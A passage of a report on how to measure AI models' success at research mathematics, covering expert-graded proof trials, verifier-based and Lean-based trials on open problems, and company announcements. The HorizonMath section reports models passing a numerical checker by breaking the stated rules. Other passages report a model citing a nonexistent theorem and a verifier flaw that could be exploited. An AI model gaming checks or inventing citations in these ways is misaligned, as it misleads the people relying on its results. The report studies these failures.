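The model can tell right solutions from wrong ones as well as before, but more than three-quarters of the solutions it presents are now wrong. If it had learned from the benchmark to report 99% confidence whenever its check passed, it would be far too confident. It could correct for this if it recognised open problems and lowered its confidence on them. To reach 90% precision on these problems, its check would have to pass at most about 0.3% of wrong solutions, a standard that a benchmark with few wrong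 solutions can barely test.

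## Expert grading of full proofs on fresh questions

Anyone checking a solution to an open problem has to judge the argument, but most mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer. In a few studies, mathematicians have instead graded models' complete proofs on questions the models were unlikely to have seen.

### Right answers with wrong arguments

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem on which the two kinds of marking would probably have given different results. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find every p for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, however the weights are chosen. This fails for p = 0.6, because with two coins of equal weight both must land heads, which has probability only 0.36. The mathematicians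 who contributed the problem suspect that it holds for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

Two AI systems offered proofs for the whole range up to 1/3, but both relied on lemmas that weren't in the papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one lemma, and a slightly weaker version of another would have settled a separate open conjecture. A third system proved the claim only for two families of values, such as p = 1/4 and p = 1/5. The referees passed that solution and rejected the other two. If the contributors' suspicion is right, grading by final answer would have reversed those verdicts.

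Guessing the right answer is also much easier when no proof is required. Eight of the ten questions in First Proof's first batch ask whether something is true or exists, so a model that guessed yes or no at random would get about four right.

A result can be true even if the argument for it is faulty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on leading AI models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, and OSVerify then caught an error that broke it. No one can tell whether a mistake breaks a proof until someone finds it and tries to fix it.

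Early results with graded proofs were very poor. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) soon after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the points, and every other model got less than 5%.

Later models overtook those scores within the year. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports expert-graded scores of 76.2% for Grok 4 Heavy and 69.0% for a version of Gemini Deep Think on the same six problems. On 18 new problems, however, Grok scored 11.1% and Gemini 61.1%. Grok's training data may have included the USAMO solutions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to similar contests. Gemini's own developers made the comparison and assembled the new problems.

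### First Proof's first batch

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented the project's first ten questions in February 2026. Most were lemmas (intermediate results) from larger unfinished works, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians posted their answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

Publicly available models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, two of which were correct. AI companies did better with systems that outsiders couldn't use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives five of an unreleased model's ten attempts a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first believed that a sixth, on problem 2, was also likely to be correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof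 autonomously* (2026) that its Aletheia system had solved six problems, according to most of the experts it consulted, though they disagreed about one. Aletheia gave no solution to the other four.

OpenAI's five successes can't fairly be compared with the public models' two. Its model was still in training, and the successes came from different versions over several days. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for clarifications after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts on some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that this wasn't a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers hadn't set rules for taking part and didn't grade the results.

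### The second batch

For the June 2026 batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. The batch had ten new problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that a human expert had checked. The systems got one submission per problem, 24 hours in total and no human help. Only publicly available models could take part, either alone or inside a scaffold.

Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. If a referee was unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers asked whether an expert could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Referees couldn't fail a correct proof for bad writing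 or missing citations.

The editors' final decisions on the 39 submissions were:

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

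At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Technical faults affected two systems' totals. ProofCouncil lost its answer to problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem flawlessly without a harness. The Momus team said timeouts or similar faults had corrupted its run.

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, was among the best. All three referees called it essentially flawless. Its proof differed from the contributors' and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

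The editors' summaries don't mention an acknowledged gap in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failed attempts. If there was none, the model's precision was 50%. OpenAI's prompt had instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof, which discouraged it from abstaining. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 included a clear statement that it didn't prove the main result, and six of ProofCouncil's other eight solutions passed.

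### Where the proofs went wrong

The referees repeatedly found that models wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, often giving a citation instead of an argument. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

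Its mistake on problem 5 was much harder to see. It cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that distinction, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the error. Momus made cruder mistakes. On two problems it tried to prove the opposite of the truth, and on another it invented a definition.

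Checking a random sample of steps would work badly on proofs like these, because most steps are correct and the errors are concentrated in the hardest mathematics. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Several systems also used other people's ideas without credit. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had already answered in print. Three systems passed by adapting his proof, and some copied his terminology and labels. Two didn't cite him, and the third cited him only as background to a different part. If the organisers had failed those three solutions, ProofCouncil would have scored five, and UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four each.

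### How much the referees disagreed

Most of the disagreements in the editors' summaries made no difference to whether a solution passed. For example, referees split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" on ProofCouncil's first solution. They debated whether its solution to problem 8 needed major revisions or should be rejected. That proof depended on a supposedly known fact that wasn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

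Some answers were on the borderline, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the scores as ranges, six or seven for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. A proof could also pass without being fit to publish. The referees agreed that UCLA's solution to problem 7 fell below publication standards, but it passed because the argument was correct.

A result can remain in doubt even after careful refereeing. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) discusses a proof that passed peer review and was published but did not win acceptance.

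### Difficulty for people and for models

Before any system attempted the problems, the contributors recorded how hard they thought each one was. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and both systems that used GPT-5.5 Pro and returned an answer solved it flawlessly. Contributors expected Problem 10 to take a strong graduate student in the field two or three weeks and thought Problem 8 was within reach of an advanced graduate student, but no system passed either problem.

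These results fit Litt's picture of uneven abilities better than they fit a single scale of difficulty. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that Lauren Williams, another organiser, thinks the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, though not necessarily harder. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, said the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea and sometimes had the right approach but couldn't complete the details.

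The headline of Castelvecchi's article is misleading, though. Each problem's contributors had already solved it, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten, and nobody gave the ten problems to a mathematician with a 24-hour limit.

### October's results

The best systems had improved by the third batch, in October 2026. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. First Proof says both scores are two higher than in June, which seems to credit ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to technical errors.

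*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the other three systems. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. MerLean solved four problems, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's base models, so a harness doesn't guarantee a better score than the model gets alone.

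Siege declined five problems and received zero for each. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, a precision of 60%, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra. Siege's abstentions therefore didn't make its remaining answers especially trustworthy, although five submissions are too few to say much. At least one other system solved every problem that Siege declined.

Another harness, Ansatz, also solved nine of the ten October problems, according to its developers, though one of the nine required lifting the time limit. A second language model graded the solutions by comparing their stated results with the published answers. It didn't review the proofs, so Ansatz's score and ProofCouncil's score of nine measure different things.

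### The Leipzig questions

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists Benchmarks in Leipzig, a benchmark by Balakin and colleagues that was compiled in the same spring as the second batch. It contains 100 research-level questions, each with a unique, well-defined answer, from 49 mathematicians. After three stages of testing, only two questions remained unsolved. This seemed very different from the result on First Proof, where four systems together had failed on three out of ten questions.

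The 98 solved questions include any that any model got right on any attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each had 20 runs at the full set, or 2,000 chances to answer:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,389 | 1,306 |
| Correct answers | 1,043 | 294 |
| Average accuracy per run | 52% | 15% |
| Precision | 75% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 ran at the highest of its five effort levels and got some reruns, while Claude ran at the middle of its five, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. It does show how much repeated attempts matter. The best average for a single run was 52%, compared with 98% for all the models and attempts combined.

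That 52% is almost the same as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five out of ten on First Proof, which suggests that much of the apparent contrast comes from counting attempts differently. However, Pro is a stronger system than ordinary GPT-5.5, which solved none of the ten problems when First Proof's organisers tried it beforehand at high effort settings with a 30-minute limit. A model with a 52% chance of solving each problem would fail on all ten less than once in a thousand times. The time limit may explain part of the drop, but the type of question or the demand for a proof probably matters too.

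Four of the June problems were effectively yes-or-no questions. Judging from the referees' comments, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all four correctly but gave an acceptable proof for only two. Four questions are too few to estimate reliably how much requiring a proof lowers the model's success rate, and two of the four answers could have been lucky guesses.

The Leipzig questions also differ from First Proof's in that they concern existing research. A doctoral student in the right area might need days or weeks to solve one, but the solution wouldn't produce a new paper. First Proof's questions come from unpublished work, and in June the organisers discarded a candidate if a model's output showed that it followed quickly from a known result. Grading the arguments behind a sample of the Leipzig answers would help separate the effect of the questions from that of the marking.

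### What ten solvable problems can measure

First Proof's scores are very imprecise because each is out of only ten problems. If the problems were a random sample, a score of seven would be compatible with a true solve rate from 35% to 93%, and a score of five with 19% to 81%. OpenAI's rise from five in June to seven in October could easily be chance, especially since the problems were different. The October problems may also have been harder, since longer proofs were allowed.

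A larger set would take a lot of experts' time. Abouzaid and Blumberg's team estimated that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Grading 39 submissions took 30 experts.

Every problem also had a known short proof, whereas an open problem may not have a short proof at all. Four of the June problems stated exactly what to prove, so the systems couldn't waste effort trying to prove the wrong answer, as Momus did on two others.

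GPT-6 Astra's results suggest how much that difference matters. Even if its true success rate on First Proof were only 35%, that would be far above its 3% on the open Erdős problems. First Proof also used fresh questions and required proofs, so those two factors can't explain the gap. The Erdős trial's harder conjectures and its Lean requirement probably explain part of it.

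## Trials on open problems under fixed rules

Expert grading was laborious even for First Proof, where every result had already been proved. Open problems have no known proof to compare answers with, so a large trial needs another way to grade them. Some researchers choose problems whose solution is a concrete object that a program can check, and others require a proof in Lean. When they also fix the problems and the budget in advance and count every failure, the solve rate is based on a reliable count of the problems attempted.

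### Answers that a program can check

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems from the research literature. Ten have known solutions and are included for comparison. The other 103 are open and come in three forms.

The first requires a closed form, an exact expression built from standard constants and functions, for a number that people can so far only approximate. The verifier accepts an expression that matches a reference value to 20 digits, or fewer if fewer are available. The second requires a result, such as a tighter packing, that beats a published record. The third requires an object that may not exist.

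One of these concerns Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 grids where each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares can all be orthogonal to each other. A program can check three proposed squares almost instantly, but if no such trio exists, a model can't earn the point, even by proving that none exists.

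The closed-form problems have the opposite weakness. Two unrelated expressions are very unlikely to agree to 20 digits by accident, but a model can compute the right number without finding a formula for it, for example by numerical integration. The rules forbid this, and a language model screens the submissions for it. Wang and colleagues counted how many answers passed the numerical check but broke the rules:

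| Model | Passed the check, broke the rules | Accepted | Accepted as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43 | 8 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 16 | 13 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 | 23% |

Without the screening, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) would have scored 53% instead of 9%. The screening model rejected answers for breaking rules stated in the prompt, not for being mathematically false. It can wrongly accept or reject answers. The last column is an upper limit on each model's precision because it leaves out answers that failed the numerical check.

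GPT-5.6 Sol Max did best, solving seven of the ten known problems and six of the 103 open ones. Experts verified all six open-problem solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of the same six, and none was in the hardest of the three difficulty tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol Max's success rate fell from 70% on the known problems to 6% on the open ones in the same format, but nobody matched the two groups for difficulty, and some of the open problems may be impossible.

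FrontierMath: Open Problems also relies on verifiers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), one of its purposes is to provide a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Even a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The set grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output.

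Despite that purpose, outsiders can't easily calculate a solve rate from what Epoch AI publishes. It retires each problem once someone solves it, so it reports no percentage scores, and in June it stopped showing failed attempts on its website.

Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable, so 5 to 20 of them may be impossible for any model to solve. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that often a verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties but can't confirm that no such object exists. An object may also exist but be too large to check.

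The same limit determines which questions can enter the set. Dan Romik, one of the three mathematicians on its editorial board, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that, for example, a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could qualify but a proof could not. The proof found with AI in November 2026 would therefore have been ineligible. Litt, also on the board, warns that some verifiers may test something weaker than the real question or have a flaw that a model could exploit.

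### Problems removed and labels changed

Epoch AI has withdrawn five problems from the Open Problems set since it began, for several different reasons:

| Date in 2026 | Problem removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March | One problem with an AI-generated solution | No solution would be publishable in its own right |
| July | A surface with many singularities | The verifier wouldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough |
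| July | An algorithm to recognise knots with unknotting number 1 | The same |
| July | A Ramsey-style hypergraph problem | Not notable enough, in hindsight |
| September | Stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | Any counterexample might be too large for the verifier |

The hypergraph problem was the first in the set that AI solved. It was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could solve it at least some of the time, and that Brian planned to publish the result.

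Epoch AI may well be right that the problem was too minor. But removing problems for lack of interest after a model has solved them lowers the apparent solve rate, unless the unsolved problems are scrutinized just as closely, while removing impossible problems raises the rate.

Assigning credit is also hard when people and models solve a problem together. At first, Epoch AI credited AI only with solutions it found autonomously and credited people with the rest. In August, Huang and colleagues solved the M23 problem with AI's help. One of them said "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear", and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. A day later, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other), which a team of three people and Claude had found.

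In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and relabelled several earlier solutions. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. This works for tracking what mathematicians can now do with AI, but it inflates estimates of how often a model succeeds alone.

Epoch AI also sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A verifier cannot leak an answer that nobody knows, but a developer with access can generate many candidate solutions and keep any that pass.

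### Lean proofs of little-known conjectures

A trial based on Lean can include any conjecture that can be stated in it. A proof of the negation also counts as a solution, so the only impossible problems are conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue. In one, Zhi-Wei Sun proposed a limit on how many terms of the form 2^k − k are needed to produce every possible remainder on division by n. A Claude model disproved this with the counterexample n = 550,172, at a cost of $56.

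Google DeepMind researchers had assembled the conjectures for their own proof system, AlphaProof Nexus. They prompted Gemini to choose 500 from a list of 2,649, preferring ones that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean, and eight were dropped for technical reasons.

With one attempt and $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100, with $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9% of the full set, though it used an older Gemini model. Each Claude Opus 4.8 success cost about $10 on average. Giving models a library of papers or a more elaborate scaffold made no difference, but spending ten times as much raised the share settled by roughly ten percentage points.

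A false pass is still possible, because the Lean statement might not match what the original author meant. The DeepMind team reviewed all 44 conjectures its system settled and found no mistranslations. Zero in 44 is compatible with a true mistranslation rate of up to about 7%. Adamczewski didn't check the rest, but he expects mistranslated conjectures to be easier than faithful ones. If so, some should have turned up among the first 44 settled, so finding none is fairly reassuring.

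The choice of checking program changed the count only slightly. SafeVerify accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions, and Comparator, the program used in the later Erdős trial, accepted 144. Comparator rejected five of the 147, all for conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had rejected after running out of resources.

Ambiguous wording can also make it unclear whether a problem has been solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier trial in which AlphaProof Nexus settled nine of 353 Lean statements based on Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. One of the other three involved the "density" of a set, but the type of density was not specified. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and the claim remains open for a third.

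Most of the integer-sequence conjectures had probably received little attention. Sun proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references or links. Earlier attempts to solve the conjectures had therefore done little to remove the easy ones.

### FrontierMath Erdős

For the Erdős trial of September 2026, Bloom included only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard.

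The 68 conjectures cover 65 of the problems on his website. Three of them come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. A proof of any one would settle all three and add 4.4 percentage points to a model's score.

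Fifty of the Lean statements came from a public library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each model could use a command line, a computer algebra system, subagents and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture. The attempt ended when the model produced a valid proof or disproof, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

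GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget.

Astra's first success was problem 74, about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that joined points differ. In some graphs, two colours are enough for any finite part once a few of its edges are deleted. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, even if the number of deletions allowed grew extremely slowly with the size of the part. Astra showed that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough for the whole graph. This took 15 hours and cost $218.

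Astra's second success was problem 126, which concerns the number of primes that divide the sum of at least one pair from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Turán proved in 1934 that this count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's proof in the official run took 16 hours and cost $247. The strongest of its several proofs shows that the count grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

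Astra also disproved problem 1 during the official run, but that result doesn't count towards its score because it went over the $300 limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered it at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that appeared to reach the limit had really cost $545 to $572, and problem 1 had cost $405.

The failures needed no correction, because an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300. One flaw remains because Astra's budget tool showed about $160 when Astra had really spent $300, so Astra may have worked at a different pace than with accurate information.

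Problem 1 may be the most historic of the three. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

The score depends heavily on the spending limit. With a $200 limit it would have been zero, and with a $500 limit it would have been three out of 68, or 4.4%, assuming the model worked in the same way. If OpenAI had charged half as much, Astra would also have scored 4.4% with no change in its mathematical ability.

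According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. A model trained on those solutions can still be compared with others on the conjectures that were unsolved at its training cutoff. But further attempts to solve the remaining conjectures have failed, so a low score on them won't mean the same as a low score on the original 68.

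### Why the score isn't just about Lean

The integer-sequence and Erdős conjectures were all open, and each required a Lean proof. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the integer-sequence subset with $200 per conjecture, but none of the 68 Erdős conjectures with $300 per conjecture. GPT-5.5 settled 26% of the integer-sequence subset, but none of the Erdős conjectures even with six times the budget. The Erdős trial also gave models a library and a more elaborate scaffold, neither of which had affected the earlier results.

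Neither the lack of a known answer nor simply having to write Lean can therefore explain the near-zero scores. The Erdős conjectures are harder, their proofs are much harder to formalise, or both. Open problems vary so widely that a model's solve rate on one set is a poor guide to its solve rate on another.

### How much two successes can show

Two out of 68 is 2.9%, which Epoch AI rounds to 3%. The earlier standard error formula gives 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% range is −1% to 7%. A negative solve rate is impossible, so the formula isn't suitable for so few successes.

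For two successes out of 68, an exact interval calculated from the binomial distribution runs from a solve rate of about 0.4% to about 10%. At the lower end, a model would get two or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would get two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At $300 per attempt, the cost of each success could therefore range from about $3,000 to $80,000, compared with the $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom calculate from the score.

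The other four models solved nothing, but each could still have a true solve rate of up to about 4%, which is higher than Astra's observed 3%. If two successes fell at random among the 136 attempts by Astra and one rival, the same model would get both about half the time. If they fell at random among all five models' attempts, one model would get both about 20% of the time. The official scores alone are therefore weak evidence that Astra is better. This fits the earlier Rasch example, where a slightly weaker model often solved nothing.

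All these calculations treat the 68 conjectures as a random sample of similar ones. But Bloom chose them by taste, with a bias towards his favourite subjects, so the uncertainty about other hard problems is wider than the range of 0.4% to 10%.

### Repeated attempts at the same conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or different agent settings. Including the official run, it settled five conjectures at least once:

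| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

That makes 14 successes in 20 attempts, or 70%. On 56 other conjectures, 172 completed attempts produced nothing.

The 70% is too high as an estimate of how often Astra would succeed again, because a conjecture is on the list only if at least one attempt worked. Leaving out one success for each of the five conjectures gives nine out of 15, or 60%, which tends to be too low. The 70% also gives the most weight to problem 74, which had the most attempts. Astra succeeded ten times out of ten on problems 74 and 126 together, and four times out of ten on the other three. So it could reliably solve two of the five, while solving the others depended on luck and on paying for repeated attempts.

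Astra's extra attempts after the official run are better evidence of a difference between models than the official scores. Astra attempted problem 74 five more times and problem 126 three more times, and succeeded every time for less than $300. The other four models had each failed once on both problems. If all the models were equally good at these two problems, results this lopsided would occur about once in 4,400 times. Comparing Astra with any single rival gives much weaker evidence, at one in 24, because each rival attempted each problem only once.

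They also suggest that repeating the official run would probably produce the same score. Every success on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every success on the other three cost more. The 0.4% to 10% interval describes uncertainty about other conjectures of this kind, and Astra's results on these 68 look more stable than that.

The 172 failures give a rough upper limit on what another run might add. If the average chance of success per attempt were above about 1.7%, that many failures would happen less than 5% of the time. At 1.7%, another attempt at each of the 56 conjectures would settle about one more on average. Some conjectures could still have a much higher chance of being solved than the average. One that Astra could solve one time in five would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time.

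After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Finding different arguments for the same result is some evidence that Astra wasn't reproducing a single half-remembered proof, though Adamczewski and Bloom stress that judging whether proofs are really different takes time.

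Extra attempts were expensive. The five solutions cost a total of over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Part of the $220,000 went to solving the same conjectures again, so the total isn't an accurate measure of what a new solution costs.

### What a Lean trial leaves out

A model could find a correct argument and still score zero because it used up its $300 budget while writing the argument in Lean. That budget would probably be too small for a proof on the scale of the Lean version of the unit distance proof, which has 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom think the scores they report may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

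Astra's solutions are consistent with such a filter. Bloom describes the arguments for problems 74 and 126 as elementary, and Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is surprisingly short. Problem 571 is an exception, since Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five. The results don't show whether models are best at finding short elementary proofs or also find longer ones that they lack the resources to formalise.

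Epoch AI avoided Lean in its Open Problems set partly to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalisation. This excluded nearly every problem that needs a general proof. Both formats also fail to credit useful partial results. For example, the Lean trial gives no credit for a proof that an Erdős conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians might regard that proof as the most that can be said about the conjecture for now.

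The Erdős trial also provides no estimate of precision. During an attempt, the model can compile its proof, read the error messages and continue working, so a mistaken argument uses time and money but never counts as a wrong answer. Because the checker accepts only correct solutions, a model that often treats bad proofs as correct can get the same score as one that rarely does.

Someone who asks for a proof in ordinary prose doesn't have that protection. First Proof's grading is closer to that situation. It passed 70% of Astra's October solutions, but every problem had a known short proof. Researchers could help fill the gap by counting how often, in the transcripts of the Erdős attempts, a model claimed to have a complete argument and then couldn't get Lean to accept it. They would still need experts to separate false arguments from correct ones that the model couldn't formalise.

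## Large runs reported by AI companies

The fixed-rule trials covered fewer than 500 open problems each. AI companies have tried thousands, and their models have solved much more famous ones. But most of their announcements are like medical case reports of a patient who recovered after a new treatment: they show that success is possible but rarely include a success rate.

### What announcements leave out

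The mathematician Terence Tao lists the main shortcomings of this evidence in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay that grew out of his lecture at the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He writes that people announce successes but not failures, and that they often don't disclose how much computing an attempt took, how much human guidance the model had, or how far the existing literature had already dealt with the problem.

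Unreported failures are the biggest obstacle to estimating a solve rate. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The solve rate was 100% if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000. In the second case, each solution cost up to $200,000 including the failed attempts, assuming that failures cost as much as successes.

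Computing costs vary widely even between one company's announcements. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The proof was for a version with an added force, which is easier than the Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the project, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

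Human guidance can be substantial even when a system writes the whole proof. Aarhus University credits one of its mathematicians, Gergely Bérczi, with choosing suitable problems for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus and validating its solutions. In another case, the system solved a question from a well-known list by Ben Green, but only for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system couldn't immediately solve that version, so the team took a likely counterexample from a numerical search, wrote the question in Lean and asked the system to prove that the counterexample worked, which it did.

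Prior literature is the hardest of these to rule out, because relevant work may be unpublished. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that researchers in the field suspected some key ideas in OpenAI's ten August proofs came from their own unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes similar questions about the Navier–Stokes proof. Using ideas from unpublished work would not make the proofs less correct, but it would make them weaker evidence that the model can find such ideas by itself.

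### Three famous successes

In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with a construction from algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reports that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a fluke.

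OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten of its August results. The results include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups (groups that finite groups can't approximate in a certain sense) exist.

The Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. L. Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. He released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, and the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

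These results show that AI can help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but they are a poor guide to how often it will. Someone who knew only about the ten August proofs would probably have expected GPT-6 Astra to settle more than two of the 68 conjectures in September's Erdős trial. The trial also had a different budget, $300 per conjecture.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

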